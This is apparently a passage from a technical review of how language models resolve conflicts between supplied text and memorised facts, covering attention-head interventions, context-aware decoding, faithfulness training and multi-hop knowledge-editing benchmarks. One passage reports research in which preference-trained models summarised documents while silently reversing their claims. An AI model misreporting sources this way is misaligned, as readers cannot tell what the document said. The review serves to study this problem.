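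Jeripity Venkata's argument about the earlier literature is weaker. It contrasts a 47% reliance on memory in Longpre and colleagues' study with 96% acceptance in Xie and colleagues'. But the 47% does not appear in Longpre and colleagues' paper, where reliance on memory varies from 1.5% to above 50% depending on the questions and the size of the model. Jeripity Venkata also describes a contradiction between experiments with one source and experiments with several, citing Augenstein for one side and Xie and colleagues for the other. But the Augenstein reference leads to Xie and colleagues' paper, so both results come from the same paper, which already explains why they are consistent.

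As Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, the new experiments also don't test whether coherence matters when a model sees only one document, because every false sentence had the same plain form. The support for that part of the theory still comes from Xie and colleagues' comparison of swapped and fluent passages.

The theory also holds that many documents can overwhelm memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives only partial support for this. Some reliance on memory, between 2% and 15%, remained after the researchers altered every document, and the model favoured the original answer when they altered only some. In Xie and colleagues' tests, going from one passage supporting each answer to two raised ChatGPT's memorisation ratio from 43.0% to 63.3%. Adding text therefore increased the model's reliance on memory when some of the text supported the old answer. The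 effect seems to depend on whether the documents agree with each other.

Jeripity Venkata also did not remove questions that the models couldn't answer, and without any document the models were right only 40% to 62% of the time. Many of the false sentences may therefore have given a model an answer it lacked instead of contradicting one it had learned. This probably also explains part of the difference between obscure and popular subjects. When its earlier answer was quoted back to it, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but only for 56.6% of those it had got right.

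The three situations are a useful guide to which results can be compared. The framework's predictions about what a model will do are supported by good evidence on the effect of instructions, fair evidence on the strength of belief, and almost no evidence of its own on the quality of the document.

### Facts that change are harder to correct

Most of these experiments use facts such as the capital of a country or the director of a film. The near-perfect rates are probably too high for facts that change, such as the name of a prime minister.

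DynamicQA (Marjanović et al., 2024), from Augenstein's group, compared static facts with changing ones. According to Jeripity Venkata, the correlation between how changeable a fact was and how the model responded to the text in the prompt had a size of 0.27, compared with 0.10 for the popularity of the subject and close to zero for semantic entropy. Changeability was the best of the three predictors, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation, so it is a poor guide to how the model will respond on any single fact.

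Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect among the 450 questions, using the number of edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. After controlling for popularity, the number of edits predicted nothing. This is a weak counterexample because the count covered every edit to the entry, not just changes to the fact in question. A film's entry can have hundreds of edits while its listed director stays the same.

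It is unclear why changeable facts resist correction. A model may have learned that a document with a different name is often just old, because it was trained on many texts that name former office-holders as current. If so, adding a date to the supplied fact should help, but none of these studies tested that.

### What to control when writing the prompt

- State each new fact in a plain sentence of its own. Changing a name in an old article leaves clues to the old answer, and Xie and colleagues found that models often followed those clues.
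- Leave out the old answer where possible. Kortukov and colleagues found that its mere presence in a document made models more likely to repeat it.
- Remove facts that the question doesn't need. Unrelated passages drew some models into irrelevant answers.
- Put the facts after the question, as Feng and colleagues advise, and try the other order too, because models differ in how they react to it.
- Tell the model to use only the supplied facts if they are complete. Otherwise, ask it to prefer them where they conflict with its memory.
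- If the model still resists, repeat the fact before trying a sterner instruction. Repetition helped in Sun and colleagues' tests, whereas the strictest wording made one of two models much worse.
- Supply the fact before the model has answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a contrary sentence 99% of the time in a new conversation and 85% after committing itself.
- Test the prompt on well-known facts that change, since results for obscure or fixed facts are likely to look better.
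- Have a person check some of the grades if a language model does the grading, because the grader may hold the old belief too.

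## How prompt and memory compete inside the model, and how to shift the balance

Rewording a prompt changes a model's input, but not how much the model relies on that input over its memory. People who run a model on their own machines can also change this balance by adjusting the signals inside the model, correcting the scores it gives to possible next words, or training it further. Most chatbots and paid services don't give users this much access.

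### How the next word gets its score

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words). A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers instead of replacing them, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks both add to the running total at each token. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time and hold much of what the model learned in training. After the last layer, the model compares the running total at the final token with every token in its vocabulary and gives each one a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to each score and divides by the sum of the results, so one extra point makes a token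 about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

Suppose a prompt states that the current UK Prime Minister is Keir Starmer and later ends with "The current UK Prime Minister is". Some attention heads can find this phrase earlier in the prompt and copy the word after it, which raises the score of "Keir". Other components respond to the subject and raise the score of "Rishi", the name learned in training. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traces this kind of recall for capital cities. One head carries the country's name to the end of the text and can itself convert it into the capital's name, while another mostly amplifies the result. Copying and recall add to the same scores, and the name with the higher total is more likely to come next.

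This competition needs no special mechanism, as Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, show with a two-layer transformer that can both copy words and recall facts perfectly. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and the copied answer otherwise. C₁ is how strongly the second layer attends to the word it could copy, and C₂ how strongly it attends to the subject of the question. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the remembered answer. Because attention appears in the exponents, a slight shift in it can reverse the outcome. Real models are far more complicated, but this may be one reason why small changes in wording matter so much.

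### Turning one head down

Because the scores are sums, researchers can calculate how many points each head adds to each word. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, did this for prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, then asked for the capital. Pythia-1.4b, a small open model with 384 attention heads, answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the capital learned in training 43%.

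Yu and colleagues then picked a head that strongly favoured the remembered capital and multiplied its signal by −0.7, so that it lowered that capital's score instead of raising it. Across nearly 63,000 prompts, the model gave the city in the prompt 86.2% of the time and the remembered capital 4% of the time. It was harder to push the model the other way, as turning the same head up raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%.

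The head was specific to geography. The words it promoted most strongly were largely geographical, and the change did not have the same effect on a broader set of facts, such as which company developed a product. On those facts, the model gave fewer answers from the prompt, fewer from memory, and more that matched neither. An operator would probably have to find a different head for each kind of fact.

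### Heads that switch sides

Even for capital cities, the effect of a head depends on how the prompt presents the false claim. Li and colleagues built ParaConflict, a dataset of six kinds of fact, in which the false claim is either a single sentence or a coherent passage with supporting detail. They switched off heads in the small model Gemma 2B one at a time and ranked them by how much this raised the probability of the prompt's answer after a single false sentence. With a coherent passage, two of the top four had the opposite effect. Switching off one of these two raised the probability by 0.13 after the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the passage. (The paper calls all four "context heads", but if removing them helps the prompt's answer, they had been supporting memory.)

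Changes that help individually can also interfere with each other. To make the model resist coherent false passages, Li and colleagues switched off the attention heads whose removal most raised the probability of the remembered answer. That probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head off and 0.24 with three, then fell to 0.14 with ten. They suggest that changing an early head alters the input to later heads and so changes how they behave.

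Their method, JuICE (short for Just Run Twice), avoids this by running the model twice. The first run records the signals of a few heads (usually about five) that had a consistent effect across different forms of conflict. The second run adds scaled copies of these signals, so the corrections come from an unmodified run. Four examples are enough to choose the heads, though setting the scale takes more data.

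When Li and colleagues used JuICE to favour memory, Gemma 2B's accuracy on prompts containing coherent false passages rose from 0.2% to 73.4%. When they used it to favour the prompt, average accuracy over five tests rose from 45.0% to 66.2%. That average overstates how well the method corrects facts, because the largest gain came from a test that required the model to end a familiar proverb with an unexpected word. On passages with swapped names, the closest of the five tests to a factual update, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 58.4%.

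### Detecting a conflict before the answer

A classifier can detect a conflict between the prompt and a model's memory before the model writes its first word. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B passages that either agreed with its remembered answer or contradicted it. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations (the residual stream) to tell the two cases apart. It did no better than chance in the early layers but reached about 90% accuracy around the 14th of the model's 32 layers. A second classifier predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, and its accuracy rose until the 16th layer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source.

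Software could use this signal to warn a user with almost no extra computation. But the main results come from passages with swapped names, so the classifier may be detecting leftover clues to the original answer as well as a disagreement with memory. Even a perfect detector would not show whether the passage or the memory was right.

### How much depends on the wording

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 open models from four families and added the other facts in ParaConflict. They calculated the two answers' scores from the residual stream after each layer and found that the scores separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

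Larger models generally relied more on memory, partly because the smaller ones had little memory to rely on. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not say who wrote any of the books even when the prompt contained no false name, so a false name had no memory to compete with. Seventeen of the 31 models, but not the largest, Qwen3-32B, also relied more on memory for countries that people write about often. The training that turns a basic model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by 12.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and increased it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3.

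The wording of the question could matter more than any of these. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". (The paper's abstract puts the largest such swing at 80 points, but its detailed results show 95.) Irrelevant text also had unpredictable effects. Adding about 100 words of plant biology between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's acceptance of the false capital from 29% to 93%, but lowered acceptance by 38.8 points in the base 3B version of Ministral-3.

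Fouilhé and colleagues left out the formatting that chat models normally receive, so the swings may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, an operator who adjusts a model's internals for one form of question should test the change on several others.

### Subtracting the model's memory

Context-aware decoding works on the final scores, so nobody has to find the right heads. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, score each possible next word twice, with and without the supplied text. The second set of scores shows what the model would write from memory. They combine the two as

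adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context,

where a sets the strength of the correction and a = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In this invented example, the supplied text has nearly persuaded the model:

| | Old answer | New answer | Probability of new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without context | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Score with context | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Adjusted score, a = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.45 | 0.72 |
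| Adjusted score, a = 1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.89 |

The context lowered the old answer's score by 1.0 and raised the new one's by 1.3. With a = 1, the method applies the same change again. In this example, any a above about 0.09 puts the new answer ahead.

Shi and colleagues set a to 1 for conflicts. On passages with swapped names, context-aware decoding raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B already followed most of these passages, and its share rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. Its accuracy on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. In Li and colleagues' tests of Gemma 2B on swapped names, context-aware decoding did almost as well as JuICE (56.9% against 58.4%).

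*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtraction can also favor nonsensical words. Suppose a third word in the example scores −4 with context and −12 without. Its probability before the subtraction is about 0.1%, but its adjusted score at a = 1 is 4, which is higher than the new answer's. The usual safeguard is to consider only words that are already plausible with the context.

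According to *CoCoA* (2025), a correction of fixed strength is too strong when context and memory agree and too weak when the conflict is subtle. Later methods vary the strength. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes one that uses attention patterns to predict how severe a conflict is and adjusts the correction to match.

### When the supplied text is false

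Context-aware decoding (CAD) relies on the context being right. To measure how much accuracy suffers when it is wrong, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, first tested which facts each model got right. They then gave it correct passages about 400 facts it had wrong, and false passages about 400 facts it had right. The table shows the percentage of true answers with ordinary decoding, CAD and the researchers' own method, adaptive regime routing (ARR).

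| Model | Correct passage: ordinary | CAD | ARR | False passage: ordinary | CAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.50 | 21.75 | 75.00 | 4.50 | 0.75 | 33.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.25 | 70.50 | 88.00 | 5.25 | 0.25 | 22.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.50 | 25.75 | 85.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 15.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.50 | 66.00 | 84.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 17.00 |

These models usually followed false text even without intervention. Given a passage that named Lyon as the capital of France, all four answered Lyon. Context-aware decoding eliminated most of the few exceptions.

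It also lowered accuracy with correct passages, which seems to contradict Shi and colleagues. The likely reason is that LLaMA-30B had mostly ignored its passages, so the method could help it a lot, whereas these models already followed theirs, and strengthening the passage's influence mainly damaged the wording. At high strength, Llama 3 8B copied whole sentences, Qwen2.5 7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral 7B produced rows of underscores. The scoring required an exact match, so these all counted as errors. An operator should therefore check that a model tends to ignore its context before using this method.

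ARR compares how confident the model is in its top choice with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more confident, ARR shifts the answer further towards the passage. Otherwise, it shifts the answer back towards memory. This recovered 16% to 33% of the correct memories. When the passage was correct, three of the four models scored 2 to 4 points lower than with ordinary decoding, although Jiang and colleagues say that ARR does not sacrifice the passage's ability to correct the model.

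ARR's weakness for updating facts is that it treats confidence as a sign of truth. In the invented example, the model gives the old answer a probability of 0.92 from memory, while its top answer with the context has only 0.55. ARR would therefore favour memory and keep the outdated answer.

Some tests count an answer as correct when it repeats a false claim from the prompt. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), for example, pairs about 1,000 school science questions with long passages of fabricated evidence for wrong answers. One passage supports the claim that branches float because wood is magnetic. The model had to answer using only the passage. GPT-4o got 96.3% of the questions right without a passage but gave the false answer only 47.5% of the time with one.

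Ming and colleagues treat this as a failure, which is fair for a model with instructions to use only the passage. Someone worried about forged documents would draw the opposite conclusion, that GPT-4o repeated a fabricated claim almost half the time. A higher score on this test therefore isn't always an improvement. (The tested models all date from September 2024 or earlier.)

FaithEval also includes passages that don't contain the answer, where the model should reply "unknown". Scores on these were 13.6 to 68.4 points lower than on the original passages. Phi-3-medium scored 75.8% on the originals but replied "unknown" to only 7.4% of the passages without an answer. If the text supplied to update a model is incomplete, the model may therefore answer from outdated memory.

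### Training a model to follow its context

Further training can make a model follow its context by default, so that it needs no adjustment when it answers. Longpre and colleagues did this in 2021 by training on altered passages, and researchers have since turned to methods that reward good answers.

Ordinary assistant training can have the opposite effect. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what the model had learned. They measured how much more often the summaries were faithful when the claim agreed. For Tulu-3 70B, this gap grew from 4.2 percentage points after training on example answers to 31.2 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

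On safety-related and social topics, the share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Developers may want a model to push back against a dangerous health claim, but readers of these summaries can't tell that the document said the opposite. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem, and it widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

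Training that rewards only correct final answers can also weaken a model's use of its context. In *GRACE* (2026), it improved the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but lowered its score for reasoning faithfully from the context from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both the answers and the faithfulness score. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also rewards individual steps in small models and reports that faithfulness was 1.73% higher than with the best competing method.

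In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead train models on examples of good reasoning. They were motivated by a benchmark of tasks that depend on new information in long documents, of which leading models solved only 17.2% on average. They had stronger models write 25,060 solutions to questions about fictional, altered or obscure material. Each solution had to extract the relevant rules from the text before using them. The stronger models did not see the reference answers, which made it harder to work backwards from them. Jin and colleagues kept 4,179 solutions and report that fine-tuning on them improved smaller models, most of all in reasoning with specialist knowledge.

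Such examples may be necessary if a model almost never follows its context, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that sometimes occurs. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with small models that play a game. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. If the models already switched tools reasonably often, reinforcement learning improved their timing, and the probability of switching after two failures rose from 56% to 77%.

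When the game records used for training showed this switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, the model didn't learn it in any of 90 runs, and switching became even rarer. At the 1-in-232 level, the model learned it in 15 of 20 runs with four to eight times as much training. A failed key is only loosely comparable to a document that contradicts a memory, but the result suggests checking how often a model follows its context before training it this way.

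Training for faithfulness can also make a model more likely to repeat false claims from its context. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a model by rewarding answers that the context supports. The model scored higher on FaithEval's false science passages, meaning it gave the fabricated answers more often, even though its training data was unrelated to FaithEval. Its average accuracy was also slightly lower than that of a model rewarded only for correct answers.

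Rewarding a model for admitting that it doesn't know deals with only part of this risk. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), if the passage doesn't contain enough information, the model gets +1 for saying that it doesn't know and −1 for answering. If the passage does contain enough, a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal −1. Let q be the model's estimate of the probability that the passage contains enough, and c the chance that its answer would then be correct. Answering pays on average q × c − (1 − q), while refusing pays 1 − 2q, so the model should answer when

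q > 2 / (3 + c).

With c = 0.5, the model should answer if it sees at least a 57% chance that the passage is sufficient. This discourages guessing from an incomplete passage, but the reward has no separate case for a passage that is complete but false. To teach a model to reject such passages, a developer would have to add them to the training data and reward the true answer instead of the one in the passage.

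## Retrieving facts step by step for multi-hop questions

The methods so far assume that the right facts are already in the prompt. An operator with thousands of corrections can't include them all. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that put every changed fact in the prompt, and both ran out of memory in most of the tests. The facts then have to come from an outside store, and a single search often misses some of those needed to answer a multi-hop question.

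### Why one change affects the whole chain

Each fact has a subject s, a relation r and an object o. A multi-hop question follows a chain of them,

(s₁, r₁, o₁), (s₂, r₂, o₂), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ), where sᵢ₊₁ = oᵢ,

so the answer to each step is the subject of the next. In the question about the birthplace of the prime minister's spouse, the relations are "prime minister", "spouse" and "place of birth". Replacing Sunak with Starmer changes o₁ and therefore s₂. The model now needs the name of Starmer's wife, and then her birthplace, although nobody's marriage or birthplace has changed. Only the relations stay the same. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) therefore treats planning the list of relations and supplying the fact for each step as separate tasks.

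A typical retriever turns the question and every stored fact into lists of numbers and fetches the facts whose numbers are closest to the question's. A search on the original question can therefore miss a fact about Starmer's wife, whose name isn't in the question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, note that the original question generally contains enough information for the first step but may not contain enough for later ones.

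The searches therefore have to run in order, and an early mistake means the later ones look up the wrong person. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a three-step chain is right only 73% of the time.

### How MeLLo works

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of that name and a retrieval method called MeLLo, which Feng and colleagues later included in their tests on TRACK. MeLLo doesn't change the model's weights. It keeps the changed facts as sentences in a store and uses a prompt with worked examples to guide the model through a loop:

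1. The model writes the next subquestion.
2. It drafts an answer from memory.
3. A retriever fetches the stored fact closest to the subquestion.
4. The model checks whether this fact contradicts the draft.
5. If it does, the model replaces the draft with the answer from the fact. Otherwise it keeps the draft.
6. The model uses the result in the next subquestion and repeats the loop until it reaches the final answer.

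Suppose the store contains the correction about Starmer and, from an unrelated update, the invented fact that Ana Ruiz was born in Cádiz. The loop could then run as follows.

| Subquestion | Draft from memory | Closest stored fact | Contradiction? | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the current UK Prime Minister? | Rishi Sunak | The current UK Prime Minister is Keir Starmer. | Yes | Keir Starmer |
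| Who is Keir Starmer's spouse? | Victoria Starmer | The current UK Prime Minister is Keir Starmer. | No | Victoria Starmer |
| Where was Victoria Starmer born? | London | Ana Ruiz was born in Cádiz. | No | London |

Only the first answer needed correcting, and the model supplied the other two from memory. The model compares its draft answer with the fetched fact, and keeps the draft when the store has nothing relevant. The retriever returns the closest fact even if it is irrelevant, so the check for contradictions also has to filter out irrelevant facts. In the third step, for example, the model must detect that the fetched sentence is about a different person.

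### Three ways the loop fails

The model may miss a stored fact because its subquestion doesn't match it, a failure Liu and colleagues call edit skipping. Asked where the current First Lady of the United States was born, a model may start with "Who is the First Lady of the United States?", which combines finding the president with finding the president's wife. If the stored fact is that Donald Trump is president, it doesn't directly contradict an outdated answer such as "Jill Biden", so the model may keep that answer.

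A subquestion can also be too narrow to bring up the new fact. For example, one test question depends on the invented fact that Los Angeles is in Asia. A later method, PokeMQA, produced a subquestion about which state Los Angeles is in, so the model did not use the invented fact.

Sometimes the model doesn't break the question down properly. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, classified these errors in the structure of the reasoning. Most often, in 42.3% of cases, the model answered without any subquestions. In another 28.6%, it failed to produce the next subquestion, and in 18.8%, different subquestions led to the same retrieved answer, so the chain stopped advancing.

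The retriever may also fetch the wrong fact. In the original tests of MeLLo, retrieval accuracy fell from 88.1% to 59.7% as the store grew. If the retriever misses a correction, the model keeps its outdated draft answer. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) describes this as a common weakness of existing methods. An irrelevant fact can also replace a correct memory, as when the model answers that Victoria Starmer was born in Cádiz. Zhong and colleagues found that existing methods often fail because they retrieve unrelated changes for subquestions that need no correction.

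Finally, the model may ignore the right fact after the retriever has found it. Given the fact that Starmer is prime minister, it might fail to detect the contradiction with its own answer, "Rishi Sunak", and go on to give the birthplace of Sunak's wife. Even when MeLLo had fetched every fact it needed, it answered only 73.1% of questions correctly. The model ignored a correction in at most the other 26.9%, since some of those errors probably had different causes, such as getting an unchanged fact wrong.

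### What the MQuAKE benchmark found

The benchmark's questions chain two to four facts from Wikidata. In the main part, each chain contains at least one invented change, such as a new nationality for a real person. A smaller part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 questions about real changes. A language model wrote three versions of each question, and a method gets credit if it answers any of them correctly, which makes the scoring lenient. Most researchers use a subset of 3,000 invented cases and vary how many of the changes apply at once.

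MEMIT gives a model new facts by editing its weights. After MEMIT edited GPT-J, a 2021 model, GPT-J gave the new fact 96.2% of the time when asked for it directly. But it rarely reasoned with the new facts. Its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from 40.5% before the edits to 7.0% afterwards, when the answers had to reflect the changes.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap has persisted in newer models. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3 8B with another method, ROME. The edited model got 86.8% of single steps right but only 17.6% of multi-hop questions. Asking an edited model to write out its reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that this improved its own method's results for every length of chain but worsened those of three other methods.

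### Errors in the benchmark

Many of MQuAKE's reference answers are wrong once changes from different questions are kept in the same store. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a change for one question makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while another question depends on his real citizenship. If a method retrieves the invented fact for the second question, its answer won't match the reference, even though it used the stored facts correctly. *DeepEdit* (2024) first reported that such conflicts invalidate 998 of the 3,000 reference answers when all the changes apply.

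Zhong and colleagues also found that changes from 100 cases affect 67% of all cases in this subset and 76% in MQuAKE-T. The effect on earlier results is smaller, because these percentages include questions whose own facts had not changed, which most earlier studies didn't test. Only 14 of the 100 changed cases had a conflict. But Zhong and colleagues are right that researchers should test unchanged questions too, because otherwise a method can score well by applying stored facts where they don't belong.

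Another 672 questions leave out part of the chain. One asks what religion Albert Mohler is associated with, when it should ask about the religion of his employer. If the stored facts are edited to give him a new employer, no method can infer from this wording that the change matters.

The corrected benchmark, MQuAKE-Remastered, contains rewritten questions, and for each one it hides any stored facts that would invalidate the reference answer. Facts can't be hidden this way once they have been edited into a model's weights, so Zhong and colleagues made a separate set for methods that edit weights. MQuAKE's creators have also released a second version of the 3,000-question subset, which fixes the conflicts between changed cases but not the missing steps.

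The corrections changed the better method's score the most. In a test with 1,000 changed cases and a small open model, Vicuna 7B, MeLLo scored 14.4% on the original questions and 14.6% on the corrected ones. Zhong and colleagues' own method, GWalk, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. With the faulty answers, GWalk had lost points for finding the right facts, so older rankings of methods are unreliable.

### Where newer methods stand

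A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, so *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter measure that also requires every intermediate answer to match the reference chain. The table shows both measures for GPT-4o-mini with all changes in the store. The first four rows come from Liu and colleagues, who used the 2,002 questions left after removing the 998 with conflicts. The other rows come from *HyperPatch* (Chan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which used the second version of the subset.

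| Questions | Method | Correct answer | Correct answer at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,002 without conflicts | MeLLo | 17.2% | 5.4% |
| 2,002 without conflicts | DeepEdit | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| 2,002 without conflicts | PokeMQA | 34.7% | 23.8% |
| 2,002 without conflicts | IRAKE | 46.8% | 42.1% |
| Second version of 3,000 | MeLLo | 35.3% | 17.8% |
| Second version of 3,000 | PokeMQA | 40.3% | 31.5% |
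| Second version of 3,000 | HyperPatch | 74.6% | 69.6% |

MeLLo's score in one study is twice its score in the other, with the same model, so the figures are only comparable within each study. In both, the newer method is clearly better, especially on the stricter measure. Fewer than a third of MeLLo's correct answers in the first study came with a fully correct chain. *Reason-KE++* (2025) criticises this family of methods because it is hard to check their intermediate steps, which lets models take shortcuts. (The strict measure may also reject some valid reasoning that takes a different route.)

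IRAKE, Liu and colleagues' method, tackles edit skipping by searching the store before the model writes a subquestion. If it finds a relevant fact, it shows the model the question that fact answers, to encourage a subquestion that matches the store. It doesn't show the fact itself yet, because contradicting what the model has learned might disrupt its reasoning. After each step, the model rewrites the original question to include what it has found. With Llama 3 8B, removing the guidance from stored facts cut accuracy from 55.2% to 42.1%. IRAKE takes 14.6 seconds per case, compared with 7.2 for MeLLo.

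GWalk instead organises the store of changed facts as a graph. The model first lists the relations in the question, such as "citizenship" and "official language". At each step, the system searches the graph for the subject and then for the relation. If it finds no close enough match, it keeps the model's own answer. This makes the system less likely to retrieve a fact about Ana Ruiz when searching for Victoria Starmer.

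HyperPatch also uses a graph but keeps all the details of an event together. A football transfer, for example, can involve a player, a club, a league and a date. If the graph splits these details into pairs, a search may combine a player's current club with a league from an earlier season. When Chan and colleagues replaced HyperPatch's structure with ordinary pairs, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 46.2%. They also found that fetching one item per search usually worked better than fetching 30 or 60.

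Xu and colleagues' method, MIRAGE, is the most recent of these. On the corrected benchmark, GPT-4o with MIRAGE answered 54.8% of questions when the store contained the changes for one case, but only 24.0% when it contained those for 100. Xu and colleagues also increased the number of documents fetched at each step from 1 to 100, so the drop isn't due to the size of the store alone.

MIRAGE repairs faulty chains and chooses between memory and retrieval when an answer looks unreliable. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the repairs matter more, although they present the choice of source as the core of the method. With GPT-3.5 on the original benchmark, repairs alone raised accuracy from 61.3% to 67.9%, while choosing the source alone raised it to 64.0%. The rule for choosing is odd for a method meant to update facts, because it favours the model's memory whenever the model is confident.

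Results are much better when the facts have really changed. On MQuAKE-T, HyperPatch with GPT-4o-mini answered 96.4% of questions correctly and got every step right in 93.6%. These questions are easier because each involves only one changed fact and almost all have two or three steps. They are also closer to what most operators need. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence about the methods than about what current models can do.

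### One new fact and the rest from memory

Methods like MeLLo store only the changed facts, so the model has to supply the others from its training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) studies how models combine changed facts with learned ones, without retrieval. One of its examples asks which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, the model has to ignore the learned fact that Paris is in France but still use the learned fact that the tower is in Paris.

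This is harder than reading every fact from the prompt because the model has to combine the prompt with its memory. If it uses only memory, it answers "France", but the prompt alone doesn't connect the tower to Paris. The question also doesn't mention that the tower is in Paris, so the model must recall this before it can identify the new premise as relevant. It has probably also learned directly that the Eiffel Tower is in France, so it can answer without recalling Paris.

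Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. Each prompt stated that one event causes another, then asked about a causal link that might depend on that fact.

| Premise in the prompt | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | About 90–100% |
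| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts memory | Heavy rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |

The last two rows exclude a version of GPT-4o that Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned on 160 examples. It reached about 90% when the premise added something new but improved only slightly when the premise contradicted what the model had learned.

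The models probably had trouble combining the new premise with remembered facts. They could follow a chain of causes when the premise agreed with what they knew. Accepting a false statement isn't the main difficulty either, since most models in Jeripity Venkata's tests repeated a single contrary sentence more than 95% of the time. But Yamin and colleagues didn't test the same questions with every fact in the prompt, so their experiment doesn't measure how much harder the questions are when models must supply some facts from memory. Some expected answers are also debatable, because a language model generated the chains of events. For example, heavy rain might not help cacti even if it expanded deserts.

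Yamin and colleagues tested whether training could teach this skill. They trained small transformers on an artificial set of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with a changed premise. The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise, which was correct whenever the premise supplied the last step. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although such questions made up a third of the training examples. Models trained on changed-premise questions from the start approached 100% accuracy on every question type. Training can therefore teach the skill, but a short round of fine-tuning may teach a model to copy the name instead.

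Step-by-step retrieval makes the mixed case easier because the model chooses between memory and a supplied fact for one subquestion at a time. An operator could also store the unchanged facts, so that the model can look up every step. Zhong and colleagues warn that unchanged facts far outnumber changed ones and that somebody has to keep the whole store consistent.

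## Training the new facts into the weights

Operators fine-tune a model on a new fact so that they don't have to supply the correction with every question. But training on a sentence mainly teaches the model to produce that sentence, and operators usually want much more than that.

### What the training loss rewards

Fine-tuning on text uses the same next-token prediction as the original training, and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more likely. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training reduces is

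loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

summed over t from 1 to T. As Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, point out, this turns one sentence into a series of separate exercises. With "The current UK Prime Minister is Keir Starmer", the model practises predicting "current" after "The", then "UK" after "The current", and so on. Only the exercises with "Keir" and "Starmer" as the answer contain the new fact.

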